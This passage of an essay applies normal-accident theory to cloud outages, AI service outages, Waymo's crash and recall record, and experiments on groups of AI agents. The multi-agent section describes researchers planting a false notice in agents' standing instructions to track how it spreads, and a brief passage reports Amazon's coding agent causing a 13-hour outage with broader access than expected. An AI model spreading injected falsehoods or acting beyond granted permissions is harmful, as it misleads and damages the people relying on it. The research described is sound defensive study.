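| Automatic rollback | Adds software that may itself act wrongly | Loosens it, because the response is faster | Shortens outages |
| Load shedding | Adds rules that rarely operate | Loosens it, by preserving spare capacity | Some users lose service so that others can keep it |
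| Blameless review | Improves people's understanding | No effect during an outage | May prevent a repeat |

Three of the five add complexity. Google warns that elaborate load shedding can start at the wrong moment, and that code nobody normally uses often doesn't work. Site reliability engineering mostly accepts complexity and tries to loosen coupling. This is a sensible choice if Perrow was right that a system must be both complex and tightly coupled to be prone to normal accidents.

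### Running with faults

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise on accidents and patient safety, the physician Richard Cook gives a similar account of why such practices are necessary. Complex systems always contain faults, and removing them all would be too expensive even if people could tell in advance which ones mattered. The systems keep working because they have backups and people work around the faults. Disasters happen when several small faults combine. Repairs and new technology change which faults are present, so nobody ever finishes removing them.

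Cook gives operators more credit than Perrow does. He thinks they stop most developing accidents and that investigators who know the outcome judge them unfairly, which is a good argument for blameless reviews. He also rejects the search for a single root cause. But his claim that one failure is never enough for a catastrophe is hard to disprove, because after any accident an investigator can count a missing test or an absent backup as a second failure.

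### Why Google added STPA

In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers give three reasons for adopting STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis. First, an error budget makes no sense for losses that must never happen, such as privacy breaches and lost data. Second, reviews teach people mainly about failures that have already happened. Third, diagrams of how data moved through Google's systems had become too large to analyze.

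A 2021 outage illustrates the method. A Google program automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for any service that seemed not to be using them. Because of a faulty measurement, it calculated that a critical service needed far less than it was using. The program delayed the cut for several weeks to give people time to object, but it never notified anyone. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

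Those weeks made the system very loosely coupled in principle, but nobody knew there was anything to stop. 9to5Google's *Google fully explains what caused Monday’s multi-service outage* (2020) describes a similar sequence in an outage that took down Gmail. An old component wrongly reported zero usage, a grace period delayed the effect, and when the grace period ended, automatic software cut the login system's capacity.

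Engineers had carefully checked how the 2021 program calculated its cuts but paid less attention to the measurements it relied on. They have since found the same imbalance in other systems. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island is an older example.

Google has used STPA to find hundreds of ways its systems could cause a loss, and each analysis took only weeks of engineers' time. Google has also reported increasing success in fixing problems before they cause outages. This is encouraging, but the number of possible failures found doesn't show how many outages were prevented. A stronger test would be to apply STPA to half of a group of similar systems and compare their later outages with those of the other half.

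### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies, and PPC Land puts its share of the world's cloud computing at about 30 percent. On the night of October 19, 2025, AWS data centers in Northern Virginia began to have problems that lasted more than 14 hours. PPC Land counts 142 affected services. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports that people lost access to Snapchat, the payment service Venmo and ChatGPT.

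AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for converting names into numerical addresses. An AWS program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses for DynamoDB. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the latest list into effect, so updates can continue if one copy fails.

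The failure happened in four steps:

1. One Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but it did not check again.
2. A second Enactor put a much newer list into effect and began to delete very old ones.
3. The slow Enactor replaced the newer list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted the old list, which left DynamoDB's main address in the region empty and prevented every Enactor from making further updates.

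Engineers located the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure. By then a second problem had developed in the software that manages AWS's physical servers. This software must check in with each server every few minutes to keep control of it, and the process needs DynamoDB, so during the failure it gradually lost control of its servers. When it tried to regain control, there were so many servers that its attempts expired before they finished, and it queued more. AWS had no set procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines, and the software had recovered by 5:28 a.m.

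Customers could now start new virtual servers, but a backlog delayed the network settings those servers needed. An automatic health check tested servers before their connections worked, so it repeatedly removed equipment from service and put it back. This overloaded the checking system, which then took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and most services were normal by 2:20 p.m.

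Customers also lost access to AWS's support site. The site moved to another region as planned, but a program there returned invalid information about customers' accounts and locked them out. AWS had prepared for the program to stop responding, but not for it to return invalid information.

The AWS outage looks more like a system accident than the Knight Capital failure does, because several ordinary events combined in a way the designers had not foreseen. The first step required at least two Enactors, so a backup helped to cause the failure, and the health check prolonged it. Cook's objection to root causes seems right here. AWS identifies the timing error between the Enactors as the root cause, but that error directly explains less than three hours of an outage that lasted over 14.

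One reason for doubt, however, is that AWS wrote the account itself and did not discuss whether anyone had warned of the fault or whether managers had put off fixing it. Another is that the fault was a type of error programmers know well, in which a program checks a condition and then acts after the condition has changed. A careful review might have found it. It would have been much harder to foresee that repairing the database would set off a second failure in the software that manages the servers.

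AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing error. It also planned to limit how much capacity a health check can remove, and to test recovery of the server-management software.

### Three other outages

A much simpler failure occurred on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world and crashed about 8.5 million of them. The company withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but many crashed computers could not receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. This was a component failure accident repeated millions of times, and a gradual release would probably have contained it.

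The outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, falls somewhere in between. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare used to detect automated visitors. The file then exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed software across the network. One fault explains the crash, but its symptoms were misleading. For a while the database alternated between good and bad versions of the file, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers first suspected an attack.

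Gradual release limits harm only if a fault can appear during the rollout. It did not prevent a Google Cloud outage in June 2025. According to *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025), Google had introduced some new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change. No such change occurred during the rollout, so the rollout never tested that part. When one was made later, it applied everywhere at once. GitLab, a Google customer, reports in its *Incident Review* that the failure affected more than 40 Google services.

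### Outages of AI models

AI model providers have had many outages, mostly with ordinary causes. On November 21, 2026, up to 75 percent of requests to ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed during a 211-minute outage. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests*, reports that database maintenance had disabled both copies of the data that the login system read. This was a common-mode failure, so the second copy gave no protection. Even if only half of requests had failed on average, the outage would have used more than two months of the error budget for a 99.9 percent availability target.

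Other outages that year affected work tools as well as chatbots. On July 7, a failure at OpenAI disrupted its coding tool, Codex, and customized versions of ChatGPT, according to IANS's *ChatGPT outage disrupts Codex, Custom GPTs and workspace analytics* (2026). On September 29, Anthropic's Claude and its coding tool failed, and the company warned users not to log out because they might be unable to log back in (Schenck, *Is Claude down for you?*, 2026).

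Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* counted 17 Claude incidents in the year to August 2026, totaling 13 hours and 59 minutes of downtime. That is about 99.84 percent availability, whereas a 99.9 percent target allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year. The tracker relies on user complaints, so this is a rough estimate.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model settings, the software that runs the model, and operations. None of these categories covers a model that responds promptly with a bad answer. Standard availability figures would count that answer as a success, and a gradual release that compared only error codes and response times would not detect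 it. The operating record therefore provides very little evidence about whether AI services' answers are safe to act on, though it provides a lot about whether the services respond.

### Switching to another provider

Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to another during an outage, but a company that has built a product on one model needs to test a replacement beforehand, because another model may respond differently to the same instructions. The company also needs to keep testing the replacement as both models change.

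When one model fails, switching to another from the same provider may not help. *You're not alone* (Sharma, 2026) reports that errors affected Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 5 together on August 24, 2026. Switching providers may not help either. *OpenAI's ChatGPT down, millions locked out from the AI chatbot* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok also had disruptions during a ChatGPT outage in early September.

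Users switching services may have contributed to those disruptions, though other causes are possible. Suppose three providers each handle a third of all requests, and one fails. If all its customers switch and divide evenly between the other two, each suddenly has 50 percent more requests to handle, far more than the 10 percent increase that crashed the servers in Google's example. Switching providers could therefore fail as a backup plan if every customer does it at once, even if it works for a single company.

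Competing AI products can also depend on the same cloud company. The AWS outage interrupted both ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Market shares such as AWS's 30 percent understate this dependence, because a business that buys nothing from AWS may rely on suppliers that do.

### Outages caused by AI

There is less evidence that AI causes outages. Nothing in AWS's account links its failure to AI, though an executive at the software company FluidCloud told SiliconANGLE afterward that AI-written code was making infrastructure more complex and fragile.

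In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a more direct case, a 13-hour interruption to an AWS cost-tracking service the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Amazon attributed the incident to user error, because an engineer had broader permissions than expected. The agent and the user error may both have contributed, since an agent can delete something important only if somebody has given it the access to do so.

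Surfing Complexity predicts that outages will get worse once AI agents are the first to respond to problems, because an agent's failed repairs could leave people with a more confusing situation than the original failure. This is plausible, given how often human repairs backfire, but it is still a forecast.

### Recovery and recurrence

Large outages keep happening at companies with skilled staff, plenty of money and strong reasons to avoid them. AWS publishes a report after each major failure, and several of these reports cover failures in Northern Virginia. DynamoDB had also failed in that region in September 2015, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes how that failure spread to other services. Perrow would have expected large outages to keep happening. But CrowdStrike's simple mistake also produced a huge outage, so a count of large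 outages does not show how many were system accidents. Somebody would have to classify the companies' reports, preferably without knowing how much damage each outage did.

Software companies run complex and fairly tightly coupled services. They have system accidents from time to time but usually restore service within a day, and most customers would rather accept these accidents than go without the services. Such quick recovery weakens the case for abandoning these systems, but it does not refute Perrow's theory, because a system accident need not be a disaster.

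The harm an outage does depends on who is using the service. The same failure might delay a film for one customer and block access to patients' records for another. A system's catastrophic potential can therefore rise when hospitals or power companies begin to rely on it, even if the software doesn't change.

These methods also need frequent small failures. Error budgets allow for them, engineers learn from them in reviews, and a gradual release deliberately exposes some users to faults that testers missed. If a hospital released new radiation treatment software this way, with the figures in Google's example, one treatment in a hundred would go wrong. An insulin pump with 99.9 percent availability could be out of action for 43 minutes a month. Google acknowledges that the definition of a safety-critical product usually sets its tolerance for failure, whereas Google's own teams negotiate theirs.

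Some of these products can gain operating experience without hurting anyone. For example, a hospital could run a new program beside the old one and compare their outputs without acting on the new program's advice. That would reveal many bad recommendations, but not how doctors and other machines would respond once the hospital relied on the program.

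## The operating record of driverless cars

A driverless car has to act on its software's output in traffic, where an error can kill someone, while a hospital can test a new program without acting on its advice. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest published record of driverless operation. Its cars rely heavily on neural networks to recognize objects and predict what other road users will do. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

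### How Waymo made the comparison

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo counts its crashes from these reports and estimates human drivers' crash rate from police records in the areas it serves.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
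|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two rows this way. It also weights the human rates towards the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because busy areas have more crashes. It counts crashes regardless of fault, but leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them.

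The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles.

### What other researchers found

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash reported from July 2021 to December 2024 and assessed whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that only 22 percent would have been, since companies had to report even trivial contact. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

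The size of the benefit depends a good deal on which human crash rate is used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, because they cover the whole urban area and do not add unreported crashes. Waymo reports a rate of 0.67 for its own cars there, which is 47 percent below even the lower human rate.

Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. They also point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". Their police data suggest that human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had the same fatal crash rate as human drivers, they would still have three or fewer over that distance about 15 percent of the time by chance.

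*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage figures. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang also found reason to be cautious about company reports. In 26 crashes the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model that read the companies' descriptions identified only seven of them.

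Insurance claims are a partly separate check, because they depend on what other people demand after a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. The insurer Swiss Re led the analysis with Waymo.

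These studies agree, but they mostly concern Waymo, and even the IIHS had to use the company's own mileage figures. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's crashed much more often. Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

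### Why opacity was not enough

Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even though nobody can fully explain how the neural networks in them work. This suggests that opacity alone does not make serious accidents inevitable. Cruise's cars also used neural networks, so something else must explain the difference between the two companies' records.

Perrow's theory requires tight coupling as well as complexity, but a car on a city street can usually stop, an option a reactor lacks. A network that misclassifies a shadow may make the car brake for no reason, which is annoying and occasionally causes a rear-end crash, but the mistake normally has no further effects. Crashes also seldom spread. The car behind may hit the wreck, but a collision in Los Angeles does not affect a Waymo in Phoenix.

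Events within a single crash are tightly coupled, leaving too little time for a remote employee to prevent it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that Waymo's remote staff do not take control of a car anyway, but answer requests from its software when it cannot determine how to proceed. Cars are loosely coupled to one another, and the good record depends on them making their mistakes at different times and places.

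### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. During this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

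The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages involving a little over 800 cars, some of which stopped more than once. Early accounts had described more than 1,500 stalled cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes and that Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

A queue like this can get worse suddenly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 35 assistants are free, each answer takes a minute, and each car needs one after every ten minutes of driving. With 350 cars, the assistants receive about 32 requests a minute and can roughly keep up. With 800 cars, they can still answer only 35 a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 23 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for about 12. A company that had seen only the smaller outage would have had little warning of the larger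 one.

The stalled cars then made other problems worse. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car's request separately.

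This incident is the closest to a system accident in Waymo's record. It combined a power failure, a cautious rule, limited staff and heavy traffic. The rule was itself a safety measure. Stopping makes a single car safe, but it became a hazard when hundreds of cars stopped together. The self-driving expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

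But it was not very hard to foresee. Smith calls the road conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and Matt Wansley had already urged companies and regulators to plan for overwhelmed remote assistants. The system also had some slack, because the jams built up over hours and Waymo was able to suspend its service and collect the cars.

Waymo's fix was fairly simple. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's product director told city supervisors that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars need not ask for help at dark traffic signals. This should prevent the same queue of requests, but it also removes a human check in the conditions that prompted Waymo to introduce it. The fix would not help if a mobile network failure kept the cars from receiving the message.

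### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway failures were more ordinary. In the Phoenix area, its cars drove into construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19 (The Washington Times, 2026). On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

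Waymo updated the software and later resumed freeway rides, but Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo issued another update on November 6, and within days three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the department cited three cars in a construction closure on Route 101, and another car that seemed to try to get around highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo said the Route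 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

These were design faults rather than unforeseen interactions. Road engineers know that cars must stay out of closed lanes, and the danger to workers is obvious. The second possible cause does involve a conflict between two parts of the software's task, avoiding hazards and obeying closures, but a tester could deliberately set up that conflict.

The fault matters here because the cars share it. The errors by the seven cars on May 18 were closer to one repeated mistake than to seven separate mistakes. This is the common-mode failure that Scharre feared in a fleet of identical weapons, though it did much less harm.

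The failed repairs are also evidence of limited understanding. Waymo knew what its cars were doing wrong and had thousands of examples of correct driving, but still needed more than one attempt to fix it. However, nobody has published how many times per mile human drivers enter closed lanes, so it is unclear whether Waymo's cars do so more often than people.

### Recalls that cover every car

On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned the closed lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier recall, in May, of cars that might slow down but not stop on faster roads when they detected floodwater too deep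 to cross.

| Problem | What went wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout | Cautious checks overwhelmed the remote staff, and stopped cars blocked traffic | Unforeseen interaction, though outsiders had warned of something similar |
| Closed freeway lanes | Software missed closures or gave them too little priority | Design fault shared by the fleet |
| Police hand signals | Cars did not stay stopped | Design fault shared by the fleet |
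| Flooded roads | Cars slowed instead of stopping | Design fault shared by the fleet |

A recall of every car partly reflects how easily Waymo can change them. To address the flooding fault, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, all affected vehicles had this temporary fix by April 20, more than two weeks before the date of the recall report. An ordinary carmaker may wait years for owners to bring in their cars, and millions of human drivers could not all learn a new rule about floods in a few weeks.

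The same channel could deliver a new fault to every car, much as CrowdStrike's update delivered one to Windows computers. A gradual release might not expose a fault that appears only in a blackout, just as Google's rollout did not expose the faulty code behind its June 2025 outage.

### What the mileage cannot measure

Waymo's crash rates are convincing because its 271 million miles include a huge number of separate encounters with pedestrians, junctions and other cars, but they include very few citywide blackouts. If Waymo doubles its fleet, it will collect miles twice as fast, but power cuts in San Francisco will not become more frequent, and each one could strand more cars.

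Suppose no fault has made many of Waymo's cars crash on the same day since its public driverless service began in 2020. If such days occurred at random once every two years on average, we would expect three in six years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 percent. The record therefore gives reasonable confidence only that such days occur less often than once every two years. Even that overstates the evidence, because the fleet was tiny in the early years and its software has changed many times.

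Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A faulty update could cancel that benefit in one day if it caused an injury crash in 19 percent of the present fleet. Nothing in the record suggests that this is likely, but a low crash rate on ordinary days is not evidence against it.

The crash data also leave out most of what happened in the fleet-wide incidents. Waymo's analysis counts a stalled car only if it is in a crash, so it omits the delayed ambulance. The comparison excludes the freeway incidents entirely. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco supervisors asked how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic and how many remote staff Waymo had for each car on the road. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to answer either question.

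Regulators could require operators to report every stoppage in a traffic lane, how long it lasted, and how long the car waited for help. They could also require drills in which an operator such as Waymo cuts off remote assistance to a few dozen cars on a closed course with the traffic lights off, then counts how many block the road. Such a drill would provide evidence about how the cars behave in a blackout before the next one happens, although it could not reproduce a whole city's traffic.

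## Experiments on groups of AI models

Waymo's cars share software but mostly drive separately, whereas companies increasingly use AI agents in groups. One agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can spread from agent to agent. Researchers can run such a group hundreds of times, record every message and change one thing between runs, which nobody can do with a city's traffic.

### Fourteen types of failure

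In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, a large collection of such runs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, report that it covers 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, which are software kits for building groups of agents. It sorts their failures into 14 types in three broad categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of each:

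| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | Ambiguous instructions, unclear roles, missing limits |
| Misalignment between agents | Failed communication, conflicting aims, different versions of the facts |
| Checking of results | No check, or an inadequate one |

A language model labelled the runs, and its labels matched those of human annotators with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

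kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 60 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.77 means the labels matched about 91 percent of the time. That is good enough for a broad picture. But a language model may overlook some of the same mistakes that the agents overlooked, so the labels probably undercount such mistakes.

The taxonomy shows that groups of agents fail partly because of how people organize them, which raises the question of whether to use a group at all. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites research by Xu and colleagues in which a single agent with the same tools and information often did as well as a group, at much lower cost. The paper also points out that designers cannot use the taxonomy to predict which of the 14 failures a planned system is most likely to have.

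Rare failures take a lot of testing to find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into broad categories and 26 narrower labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 81 percent of the labels, and it took 2,000 runs to reach 99 percent. Combinations of failures would be even harder to find, since 26 labels make 325 possible pairs. Most of the 14 failure types, such as an ambiguous instruction that leads to the wrong result, look like component failures. To find system accidents, researchers would have to look for runs in which several problems together caused the failure.

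### How one error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single error in groups of agents and tracked it. They put the error, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted agents that repeated or relied on the notice as affected, but not agents that rejected it. They tested six frameworks with three designs.

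| Design | How the agents communicate | How the error spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | One agent at a time |
| Star | A central agent directs the others | In a sudden jump, once the central agent accepted it |
| Mesh | Agents broadcast messages to one another | Almost at once, within three steps |

In five of the six frameworks the error reached every agent, even in some groups with an agent assigned to review the others' work. In the star design, an error that began with the central agent spread to the whole group, but one that began with an ordinary agent affected only 10 to 16 percent of it. The central agent is a common-mode connection in Perrow's sense, since all the others depend on it.

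Xie and colleagues also fitted a simple model to the results. If *m* of the agents that another agent listens to have accepted the error, the chance that it accepts the error in the next round is

1 − (1 − β)^m

where β is the chance that any one of them passes it on. In the mesh groups β was 0.37, so an agent that heard the error from one other agent had a 37 percent chance of accepting it. With three the chance was 75 percent, and with five it was 90 percent. A second number, the rate at which agents dropped the error again, was at most 2.5 percent a round in every design. Repetition made the error more convincing, although all the repetitions came from one source.

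The error spread to every agent partly because the researchers put it in the agents' standing instructions, which agents generally follow. When the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely corrupted the final result, except in one setting, where it did so in 47 percent of tasks. False messages that looked credible did much more damage. Groups of agents can evidently filter out some errors, but they are vulnerable to errors from a source they treat as reliable, such as an old company notice.

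Xie and colleagues then compared several safeguards. Their own safeguard splits each message into claims, checks these against claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory ones back for correction. The figures are averages over several kinds of false message, and tokens measure how much computation was used.

| Safeguard | Final result free of the error | Final result also usable | Tokens per usable result |
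|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Software screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Software restricts which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |
| Claim tracking, cheapest version | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim tracking, strictest version | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

Two of the safeguards kept errors out mainly by preventing the group from finishing its work. Claim tracking did much better, but only because it could stop a message. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the ability to block or send back a claim, just 3 percent of results were free of the error, compared with 2 percent with no safeguard. Knight Capital's 97 warning emails were similarly useless, because nothing stopped the orders. Blocking a claim loosens the coupling between agents, because the claim has to be checked before other agents can build on it.

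The strong result for claim tracking may not hold in ordinary use, because the researchers had built a collection of facts for the software to check against. A company often has no such collection for the questions its agents work on.

These cascades also support only the tight-coupling half of Perrow's theory, because each began with one error and spread along connections that the designers had specified. An experiment closer to a normal accident would introduce two errors that are harmless separately and test whether they do damage together.

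### Models that make the same mistake

A group of models can also fail without exchanging messages, if they all make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of several hundred models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

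More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when different companies had made them. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' statistical model implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would share about 60 percent of their wrong answers, rising to about 74 percent if each were one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same maker added only 2 percentage points. On the second leaderboard, accuracy had a smaller effect, raising agreement from about 40 to 45 percent, and having the same maker added almost 7 points.

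Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would then both be marked wrong for the same correct answer. That would affect strong models most, so it is unlikely to explain all of the agreement, because nearly every pair of models on both leaderboards, including weak ones, agreed more than chance would predict.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reported 160 questions, out of some 12,000, that all 37 models tested failed. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 newer models from 21 providers and found 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent) that all of them failed. Chen had calculated an expected rate of about 2 percent from the correlations between pairs of models, so measuring models two at a time can make a large group look safer than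 it is. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

The form of the question also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave models 79 science questions twice, once as multiple-choice questions and once without the answer choices. At least one model got each multiple-choice question right, but every model got the same 10 questions wrong without the choices. Some model in a large group can guess correctly from a list, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models fail together in ordinary work, which comes without a list.

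### Choosing a different checker

Many companies use one model to check another, and may choose one from a different maker in the hope that its mistakes will differ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models. They looked at how often two models would both accept the same false claim, which depends on each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

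both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Using a method that reads a model's judgment from its internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 percent of false claims. A correlation of 0.26 raises this to 3.3 percent, and 0.36 raises it to 4.2 percent.

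The models' individual error rates were higher than in this example, and the benefit of mixing families was small. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for two models from different families. With a second way of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent for same-family pairs. A checker's accuracy probably matters more than who made it.

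Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. Two models that accept both statements must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, the test misses their error because their answers are consistent. A company could use such pairs of questions to catch contradictions in daily use, but not to show that two models are right.

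### What voting achieves

Some developers ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose five models each err 10 percent of the time, and a vote fails when at least three are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from one cause common to all five. On 5 percent of questions that cause makes every model wrong. On the other 95 percent, each model errs independently about 5.3 percent of the time, which keeps its total at 10 percent. The majority is then wrong in

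0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 5.1 percent

of cases, about six times as often. Adding voters does little to help.

| Models voting | All errors independent | Half the errors share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Adding more voters cannot bring the last column below 5 percent. Chen's 67 models behaved somewhat like this, in that they all failed on the same small share of problems.

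Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make a much stronger claim for voting. They work at Lyzr, a company, and describe a system in which up to 13 agents vote on each step of a task. They report 3.4 errors per million steps, from models that each err 5 percent of the time. That figure depends on the errors being independent, yet they measured a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. Their own formula for correlated errors then gives an upper limit of

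0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 0.004

or about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the rate they report.

Patel and colleagues say the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but this rests on an algebra mistake, and solving their formula correctly for 13 agents gives a limit of about 0.00005. The system also adds votes only when the first five agents disagree, which happened in about 11 percent of steps, so an error that all five shared would pass without further checks. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct such errors. To confirm an error rate of 3.4 per million with 95 percent confidence, they would need about 880,000 steps without an error.

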